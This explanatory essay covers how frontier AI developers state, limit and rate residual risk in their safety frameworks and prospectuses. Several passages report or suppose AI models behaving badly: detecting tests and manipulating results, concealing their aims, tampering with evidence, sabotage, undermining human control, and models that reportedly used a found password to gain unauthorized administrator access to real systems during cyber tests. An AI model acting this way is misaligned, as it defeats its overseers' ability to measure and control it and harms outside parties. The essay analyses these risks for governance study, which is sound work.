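# Residual-risk statements by AI developers and their effect on decisions inside the companies

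## What residual risk is and how developers decide to accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The term comes from safety engineering, where it is used by people who build weapons or medical devices. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. In these and related documents they acknowledge that some risk will remain, set a limit on how much they will accept, and rate how much they think there is now.

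ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. According to the guide, every product has hazards and so carries some residual risk. "Safe" therefore means free of risk that is not tolerable, which is a weaker claim than the public tends to understand by the word. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word "safety" as a description where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

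Residual risk is also harder to estimate than its definition suggests. A 2009 ISO vocabulary, reproduced in BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. An estimate covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of, so it can leave out part of the residual risk.

### From hazard to acceptance

Engineers judge residual risk by following a fixed sequence of steps, and AI developers have adopted its outline. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes every step, under much the same names.

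Google's staff first identify ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work back to the smallest set of abilities the model would need. That set is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyber attacks, for large-scale manipulation, and for AI that speeds up AI research. It groups misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, with the last of these.

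Developers next assess inherent risk, the risk a model would pose with no safeguards. Google tests whether the model has the dangerous ability, and sets alert levels meant to go off before the model reaches the threshold. The testers have to be conservative, because outsiders may try much harder than the company did to draw out a dangerous ability.

Developers then add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, while others, such as safety training and monitoring, act on how people use the model. Engineers rank safeguards by reliability. They design the hazard out if possible, add a guard if not, and use warnings and instructions as a last resort. According to the ISO/IEC guide, a safe design tends to stay effective, while guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. AI developers have trouble designing hazards out. *Clear, Compelling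 Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a model that has picked up knowledge relevant to weapons from its training data. The data is too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model with human feedback, finds the result imperfect, and adds further guardrails, but none of these layers removes the hazard.

The residual risk assessment covers the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Google tests its security with staged break-ins and its deployment safeguards with experiments and threat modelling. For a model that has reached one of the most serious thresholds, it also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should add safeguards and assess again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum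 and colleagues, 2026) lists the alternatives if that fails, which are to halt the release or recall a model already on the market.

The sequence ends in risk acceptance, the decision by a named person or body to go ahead with the residual risk. The US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) requires the responsible authority to formally acknowledge and document its acceptance, after a review that includes the system's user. Feakins and colleagues call the decision-maker the risk owner, who either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. The owner may also have to accept a side effect of the measure that reduced the risk. In their example, training with human feedback makes the model more prone to flattery.

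AI developers mostly write their own criterion for accepting risk, usually a capability threshold, and apply it themselves. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches no threshold is considered acceptable for that reason alone. A model that does reach one needs safeguards that bring the residual risk to an "acceptable level", and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Ziosi and colleagues also criticize the industry in general because developers often leave no safety margin for errors in their own assessments and tend to accept risks one at a time, without a stated way of judging the total.

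### Admissions, limits and ratings

Three kinds of public statement come out of this process, and it is easy to read one as another.

A general admission is a developer's statement that its approach cannot remove all risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one in its passage on chemical and biological weapons. The company expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

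A limit is a statement of how much residual risk the developer will accept, in words or in numbers. OpenAI states its limit in words, committing not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes this commitment.

A rating is a published judgement of how much risk remains now. OpenAI rated its models o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" risk because they could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. This is an imperfect early example, because the stated reason is the models' abilities rather than the risk left after safeguards. In its newer risk reports, which it publishes periodically, Anthropic rates the residual risk of its models and explains why, aiming to weigh abilities and safeguards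 together.

These three kinds of statement can fail in different ways. Almost no event could prove a general admission false. A developer can break a limit, but if the limit is that a risk be "sufficiently minimized", an outsider would struggle to show that the developer had broken it. A rating can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest and competent.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model with no safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling a catastrophic attack, and its developer has published a limit of 1 in 10,000.

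| Share of attempts the safeguards stop | Residual risk per year | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (inherent risk) | 1 in 1,000 | Broken |
| 80% | 1 in 5,000 | Broken |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | Just met |
| 95% | 1 in 20,000 | Met |

Suppose a developer estimates that the risk without safeguards is 1 in 1,000 and promises to keep it to 1 in 10,000 or less. It believes that its safeguards stop 95% of attempts, which would reduce the risk to 1 in 20,000, so it releases the model. If the safeguards actually stop only 80%, four times as many attempts get through as the developer thinks, and the risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the promised limit. The developer's rating was wrong and it has exceeded its limit without knowing, although its general admission that no safeguard is perfect is still true.

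An error of this size can occur even when the testing is good. If a blocked attacker can try again, and each try has an independent 5% chance of success, about 23% of attackers who try five times will get through. The residual risk is then roughly 1 in 4,400, even though the safeguards stop 95% of single attempts.

The limit also applies to only one company. If ten developers each pose an independent risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, their combined risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year. That is five times the limit each developer set for itself, even though each is at half that limit.

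Absolute risk is the total risk, whatever other developers do. Anthropic's reports use the term for the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, which would be the 1 in 2,000 if there were ten such developers. Marginal risk is what one developer adds to the risk that already exists because of others. Suppose a rival's equally capable model has no safeguards and by itself puts the total risk at 1 in 1,000. If our developer then releases its model with a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the model attracts a separate set of attackers, the total rises to about 1 in 950. More likely, the attackers are the same people, who would use the rival's model anyway, so the increase is even smaller. The marginal risk is therefore small, although the total is about ten times the developer's own limit.

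Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether to accept the risk of misuse. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning holds where attackers can switch from one model to another. It would not apply to a model that does harm on its own initiative inside the company that built it, because another company's model would not otherwise cause the same harm. Google does not list this consideration when it judges deployment safeguards against misalignment. Even for misuse, the argument is weakened by the fact that every developer can use it. If ten developers all release models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing.

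Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to an acceptable level of absolute risk regardless of its competitors. Its 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning is that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company's risk reports are to cover both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

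### How the practice reached AI companies

Much of the early vocabulary is military. In *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, McAllister and Turner, of the US Air Force and the arms maker Raytheon, trace it from a 1962 document on ballistic missiles to the first edition of the US standard MIL-STD-882 in 1969, and date the introduction of risk acceptance to the 1977 revision. Under that revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), a contractor who could not reduce a catastrophic or critical hazard to an acceptable level had to present alternatives to the managing office immediately. The 1993 revision, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, required contractors to document each residual risk and explain why they had not fully resolved it. McAllister and Turner attribute the standards' probability bands to committee work, and the one-in-a-million threshold to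 the munitions field, where so low a probability seemed unattainable.

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework for AI in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023 too, and the version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page starts on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they promised to publish frameworks setting out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not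 to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies have since joined these voluntary commitments, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Companies revise their frameworks often, so a limit quoted from one needs a date. Anthropic's reached version 3.4 in July 2026.

### What would count as an effect

A company can write all of this down without changing what it does. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for safety arguments that rubber-stamp a decision. A statement about residual risk has affected behaviour if some decision, budget, delay or safeguard would have been different without it.

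Suppose the developer in the invented example discovers before launch that its safeguards stop only 80% of attempts. If it delays the model and pays for better filters because 1 in 5,000 breaks its published limit, the limit had an effect. If it would have bought the same filters anyway, for fear of a scandal, the limit only described what the company was going to do. If it rewrites the limit to 1 in 4,000 and launches on schedule, the limit did not change its conduct. Anthropic says one past success of its policy was working as a "forcing function", a public goal or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. That is a claim about what would have happened without the policy, which companies seldom put on record. The strongest evidence would be a case in which a company changed a plan after someone checked it against the statement.

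## Why developers say publicly that some risk remains

The leading AI companies say publicly that some risk remains, though they could publish only their safeguards. Their reasons affect what they do afterwards. A public target requires further work from people in the company, whereas a warning that lawyers wrote to head off a lawsuit does not.

### What testing cannot show

In three places in its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee safety. For chemical and biological weapons, it says that attackers keep adapting. For misaligned models with wide access to sensitive systems, it says that models may get better at detecting tests and manipulating the results. For AI that could automate research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about such advanced systems, partly because the risk also depends on other companies.

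The technical reasons concern how little tests can prove. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model and none succeeds, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate just under that bound, a million attempts by outsiders would still produce almost 3,000 dangerous answers. The bound also applies only to attempts like the testers', and attackers look for methods the testers did not try, so their success rate may be much higher. A model that recognizes tests may also behave well during them and badly in use.

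In the February post announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The evidence could also become less reliable as models improve. Once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and Anthropic recommends that developers then consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

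These are good reasons not to promise zero risk, but they reveal little about how much risk there is. The same disclaimer would be true whether a model had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rating the risk that Anthropic's models would take misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". They did not call it negligible because they were only moderately confident that Claude Opus 4, the main model they examined, had no consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were not claiming to have met a risk level set in advance.

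### The argument from other developers

The February 2026 rewrite added a reason that does not depend on testing. It is Anthropic's case for dropping its earlier promise on absolute risk, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk of catastrophe from AI depends on what several developers do, and the total is what matters to society.
2. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
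3. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.
5. A company should therefore commit on its own only to what it can achieve whatever the others do, and recommend the rest to the whole industry.

Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In the February post, it adds that some safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement alone, such as a security standard from the research organization RAND meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls the standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it would take help from national security agencies.

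Google DeepMind argues in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value if only one company adopts them, so Google's own adoption protects society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This gives Google a reason to want the same rules for everyone, but it does not imply that Google would make matters worse by adopting the safeguards first.

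Anthropic attaches conditions to its argument. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue the same, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. If the race is close and some competitors are careless, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not commit to one. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

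Critics answer that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announces a public statement, backed by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders, charging that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds support for the charge in Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

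The disagreement is about how rivals would respond to a pause. In a hypothetical case, a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and its rivals together add 4. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 5 to 4, unless the rivals become more dangerous in its absence. The pause would make the world less safe only if the rivals' share rose above 5. That might happen if they had been borrowing the careful developer's safety research or copying its standards. But the careful developer may also have been making its rivals hurry, in which case their share would fall once it paused. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either effect, so the company's conclusion that the world would be less safe if it paused while others carried on rests on its own judgement.

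Anyone who accepts the collective argument should also want binding rules for every developer. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of working against such rules, including enforcement before harm occurs and whistleblower protections, while keeping up an image of support for them. In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the companies building the most capable models test for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the proposal, asks for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Both positions fit the collective argument, but publishing a proposal is easier than backing a particular bill, so the company's lobbying record is better evidence of whether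 it supports binding rules.

### Candour towards staff and the public

Anthropic also presents its admissions as a matter of openness. It intends its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if the marginal risk is small. Without that promise, the company could truthfully report the small marginal risk and omit the larger absolute risk. At least 200 employees are to see each report in full, and other staff with regular clearance are to see a version with few redactions. These readers can object if the public version omits something important, which gives the company a reason to be frank that does not depend on its good intentions.

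Another aim is political. In the February post, Anthropic says it hopes that publishing the gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry will raise public awareness and lead to better policy. Bowman and colleagues had a more academic motive. They said they released their report "in the spirit of showing our work", and they published it before settling all their disagreements with the reviewers.

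Individuals at Anthropic go further than the company's documents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, chief executive Dario Amodei likens the arrival of powerful AI to a technological adolescence that a civilization has to survive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and was one of the internal reviewers of the pilot report, put it at more than 10% within the next decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. These figures concern a different risk from the one rated "very low". Hubinger was worried about a future superintelligence and said that the risk from current models remained low.

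### What Anthropic told investors

Developers also disclose risk out of legal caution, though they seldom advertise this reason. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, explains that companies selling shares on Wall Street must disclose the risks to investors. Investors can sue if a company leaves out an important risk. For example, the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its share offering has 93 pages on risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long, about four and a half times the length of Meta's when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

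Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also applies several of its technical reasons to its own business:

- Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
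- Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures.
- The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

The length of the list is weak evidence of how worried the company is. A company can be sued for omitting a risk but loses little by including an unnecessary warning, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. These warnings are general and mostly describe what "could" happen, so an investor cannot work out from them how likely a catastrophe is.

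The filing gives more detail about past incidents. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model found a password, used it to get administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

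Readers disagree about the filing's tone. Mills considers its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both can be right, because Mills compares the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's other statements.

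### What critics suspect

Some critics think the statements shift responsibility away from the company. Chakravorti (2026) comes close to this charge in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, which objects that the filing covers the risks to investors at length but barely covers the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus to cover those. An investor who has read the warning can decide not to buy, and one who buys anyway will have a weaker claim if the harm occurs. People outside the company get no such choice. Anthropic's own warning about insurance strengthens the complaint, because if insurers cannot cover a catastrophe, much of the loss will fall on the victims or on governments.

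Anthropic's June proposal, which would make developers answerable to a government agency, is its closest reply to the charge that it wants to hand the problem to others. The proposal does address that charge, but it doesn't increase the company's liability until a legislature adopts something like it.

A more common suspicion is that the warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors will pay enormous sums only for a very powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilization. Richard Seymour makes the same case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and adds that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI already does. Anthropic has even put the danger into a July commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026)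 describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*.

People who have worked on the technology reply that their warnings are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger publicly agreed. Coxon was accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so he had little reason to protect their image. Anthropic responded to his resignation by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. This doesn't refute Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, because he accepts that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product.

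If Anthropic's warnings were mainly a sales pitch, they should be most prominent when the company is raising money, yet Mowshowitz found them muted in the share prospectus. Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies mostly sell convenience when they pay for airtime. Telling a corporate customer that you may get worse at measuring your model's alignment is also poor advertising. The break-ins fit either explanation, because a model that can hack real systems is both alarming and impressive.

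When the same careful phrases appear in a report every few months, the risk can also start to look like an ordinary part of doing business. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the filing, saying that Anthropic treats alignment problems as mostly prosaic and tries to sound like a normal company. The financial press has sometimes taken a similar tone, as when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and drafted its own version of the lawyers' wording. Other readers are far from used to such warnings, and Newport objects to them outright in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*. Anthropic's closest thing to a reply is its rule about acknowledging absolute risk, which should keep the danger in the reports but cannot stop readers from getting used to it.

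### Four predictions about what happens inside the company

A company's motive for stating publicly that some risk remains does not determine how the statement affects its later decisions. Executives may adopt a limit for publicity that engineers then have to meet, or sincerely admit a risk without changing any plans. There are four competing predictions about what follows such a statement, and each implies different evidence.

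Anthropic believes public commitments act as a forcing function. It hoped its first policy would make staff treat safeguards as launch requirements, and says it built better filters for chemical and biological content to comply. It intends its newer Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it grades itself, to secure resources for work that conflicts with short-term commercial priorities. The clearest evidence that a public statement works this way would be a dated record of staff checking a plan against it and then changing the plan. Budgets could also be evidence, if the company funded safeguards named in the statement but not equally useful ones it left out.

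A commitment with serious consequences for the developer can also distort assessment. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would delay its launch, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find that it has not. They can do this without lying when results are ambiguous, as they are in biology. In the February post, Anthropic acknowledges a related temptation to define its higher levels of safeguards so that compliance was easy, but says it judged that this would defeat the policy's purpose. If assessments were distorted, borderline results would nearly always be judged to fall below the threshold, or definitions would change shortly before a model would have crossed it. Anthropic says that it has instead applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

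Admitting a risk may instead make people feel they have permission to take it. Once a team has written that some risk remains and an executive has signed the statement, people may feel the matter is dealt with and do less about it than if nobody had raised it. In that case, efforts to reduce the risk should decline after publication. The same open problem might appear in report after report without an owner or a deadline, and staff might answer an objection by pointing out that the report already discloses the risk.

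The last prediction is that the statement changes nothing inside the company. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt the formal policies outsiders expect to look legitimate, then keep those policies separate from daily work so that the two do not interfere. They called this decoupling. In an AI company, one group would write the risk reports and another would set the launch dates, and neither would affect the other. If this prediction is right, budgets, launch dates and safeguards would follow the same course as before the statement, or the same course as at similar companies that made none.

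The developer in the earlier worked example promised a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, then found before launch that its safeguards stopped only 80% of attempts. Each prediction implies a different response:

| Prediction | What the developer does with the 80% result |
|---|---|
| Forcing function | Delays the launch and pays for better filters, because the limit requires it |
| Distortion | Drops the hardest attacks from the test as unrealistic, reports 92% and launches |
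| Permission | Reports 1 in 5,000 as a known residual risk, launches, and cancels planned work on the filters |
| Decoupling | Reports 1 in 5,000, launches on the date already set, and carries on with the filter work already planned |

Permission and decoupling look alike from outside because the model launches on schedule in both cases. They differ in whether work on the filter continues, so telling them apart requires evidence of that work as well as launch dates. A forcing function and distortion can occur together, since a harsher penalty for a bad result gives staff more reason both to fix the problem and to avoid finding it. A rating with no limit attached should weaken both incentives, although Bowman and colleagues say that the work on their report supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

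## How safety frameworks word the limit and how the wording is applied

A limit can change a decision only if someone checks a plan against it and finds that the plan fails. How easy this check is depends on the wording, which differs between companies. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, from April 2026, and Anthropic's is at version 3.4, from July. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and added a companion document in May 2026. By August it was rewriting the framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). All three companies state their general limit without a number.

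### Google's "acceptable level"

Google DeepMind sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. At a Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in version 3.1, the harm could be significant but not severe. So far Google has set tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

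Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches neither kind of level, because such a model should lack the abilities needed for a serious attack. The capability tests are therefore very important, since a model that narrowly misses every level needs no residual risk assessment. To guard against near misses, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses one, staff and, if needed, outside experts examine how close it is to the critical level. If they conclude that it is still far away, they may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But if staff were distorting their assessments to avoid delays, one of the first signs would be a series of alert thresholds moved soon after a model crossed them.

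A model that does reach a misuse level needs safeguards that bring its residual risk to an acceptable level. Google lists what it will consider:

- how well the safeguards work
- how widely it will release the model
- what abilities and safeguards other public models already have
- how often people have misused such models before, and how badly

The framework attaches no weights to these factors, and the answer can change while the safeguards stay the same. For example, a hypothetical model might reach Google's cyber level and have safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten. If Google offers it only to a few hundred vetted security firms, the narrow release counts in its favour. If Google opens it to everyone, the same safeguards may fall short. They may still be good enough if a rival has already released an equally able model with weaker protection, but too weak if records show a wave of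 attempted attacks. An employee who thought the launch broke the limit would have to win an argument about all of these factors at once.

Google reasons that if few people have tried to misuse models at a given level of ability, safeguards for the next one need not be as strong. But past misuse is a less reliable guide when models have only just reached that level, because the record is short and attackers may not have found out what the models can do.

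Google also words its test in terms of marginal risk. Its reviewers find safeguards adequate if, with them in place, the proposed release would increase the likelihood of harm by no more than an acceptable amount. Google adds that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A safeguard's burden on innovation can therefore count against it, although Google does not explain how much extra risk a given burden would justify.

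Separate rules cover the security of the model's weights. For its misuse levels, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government to a baseline from RAND. Google argues that stricter security for cyber is probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders can automate their work too. It can also judge another level of security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers give similar models, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This is the only place in its acceptance rules where Google explicitly weighs benefits against risks.

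Several of the rules skip use inside the company:

| Google's rule | Release outside Google | Use by Google staff | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Safeguards for models that speed up AI research or may be misaligned | Applies | Applies to high-risk uses | Does not apply |
| Security of the weights | Applies | Applies | Applies |

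Google leaves its own staff out of the misuse rule because it thinks background checks and access restrictions already address the risk from insiders. Internal uses count as high-risk if they could enable a severe threat. Examples are building the company's security infrastructure and automating AI research. Google has to complete the main capability assessment only before a model's first release outside the company, so staff could be using the model before the assessment is done. Google may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it judges the residual risk acceptable.

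The gap matters because models can do harm before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another organization's systems while running a cybersecurity test. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Google's misuse rule would not cover such an accident, and its misalignment rule might cover it only if Google had classed the test as a high-risk internal use.

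Google says "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a route for escalation, but it names no person or committee. The US military standard described earlier, by contrast, requires a responsible authority to document its acceptance. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard but calls the new governance section thin, and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. That objection is more serious for Google than it would be for a company with a numerical limit, because the meaning of a limit based on judgement depends largely on who makes the judgement.

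### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each of three areas: High, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical, where it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

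| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
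| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the same standard applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On a literal reading, the halt could end once the company had written down what it needed, before building it. The separate requirement for adequate safeguards during development would still apply.

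OpenAI has set out steps for deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. Staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, match each to safeguards, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. They can argue that malicious users are under control because the model will not help them, monitors will catch them in time, or only trustworthy people will have access. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk.

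OpenAI's framework does not specify how much assurance a safeguard must provide. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised stronger requirements for what its wording on risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, finds the structure more sensible than before but objects that the passages on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Staff must therefore choose the level for each safeguard, and outsiders cannot learn from the framework what it will be. A company could meet every procedural requirement whether it set a demanding level or a lax one.

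OpenAI is much clearer than Google about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The board's safety committee can review such decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisers have limited independence, since the company's leadership appoints them for one-year terms and can act without them. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The group's advice is recorded in writing, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive material, so an employee could discover that the chief executive had overruled the group.

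Self-improvement fits the limit less well than the other areas. OpenAI's general rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of any High model, but for High self-improvement the only specific requirement is security controls. OpenAI treats that level mainly as a deadline for significant progress on safety research and security. One of its two tests for Critical can be met only after months of faster progress. The model must speed up research so much that a new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace must last several months. In three months, about three new generations would be produced before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The other test, a superhuman AI research scientist, is meant to catch the change earlier. Google's threshold for accelerating research also comes late, because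 a model reaches it only once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially.

In 2025 OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. By the company's own account, then, the "medium" rating it had given o1-preview was a level with no operational role. Few developers have said so plainly that a published rating no longer affected their work.

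### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Its reasoning is that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

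1. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

The third condition requires OpenAI's safeguards only to be stronger than the weakest in the market. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempted attacks and a rival releases an equally able model whose safeguards stop 50%, OpenAI could relax its own to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Out of every hundred attempts on OpenAI's model, 40 would then succeed instead of 5. If attackers could already use the rival's model, the overall risk may hardly change, so OpenAI could meet the first condition too.

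The clause can also require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI promises to keep them above the rival's, so if the rival improved to 90%, OpenAI would have to go above 90% again. The first condition should rule out relaxing safeguards against a misaligned model, since the comparison with rivals makes sense only for misuse.

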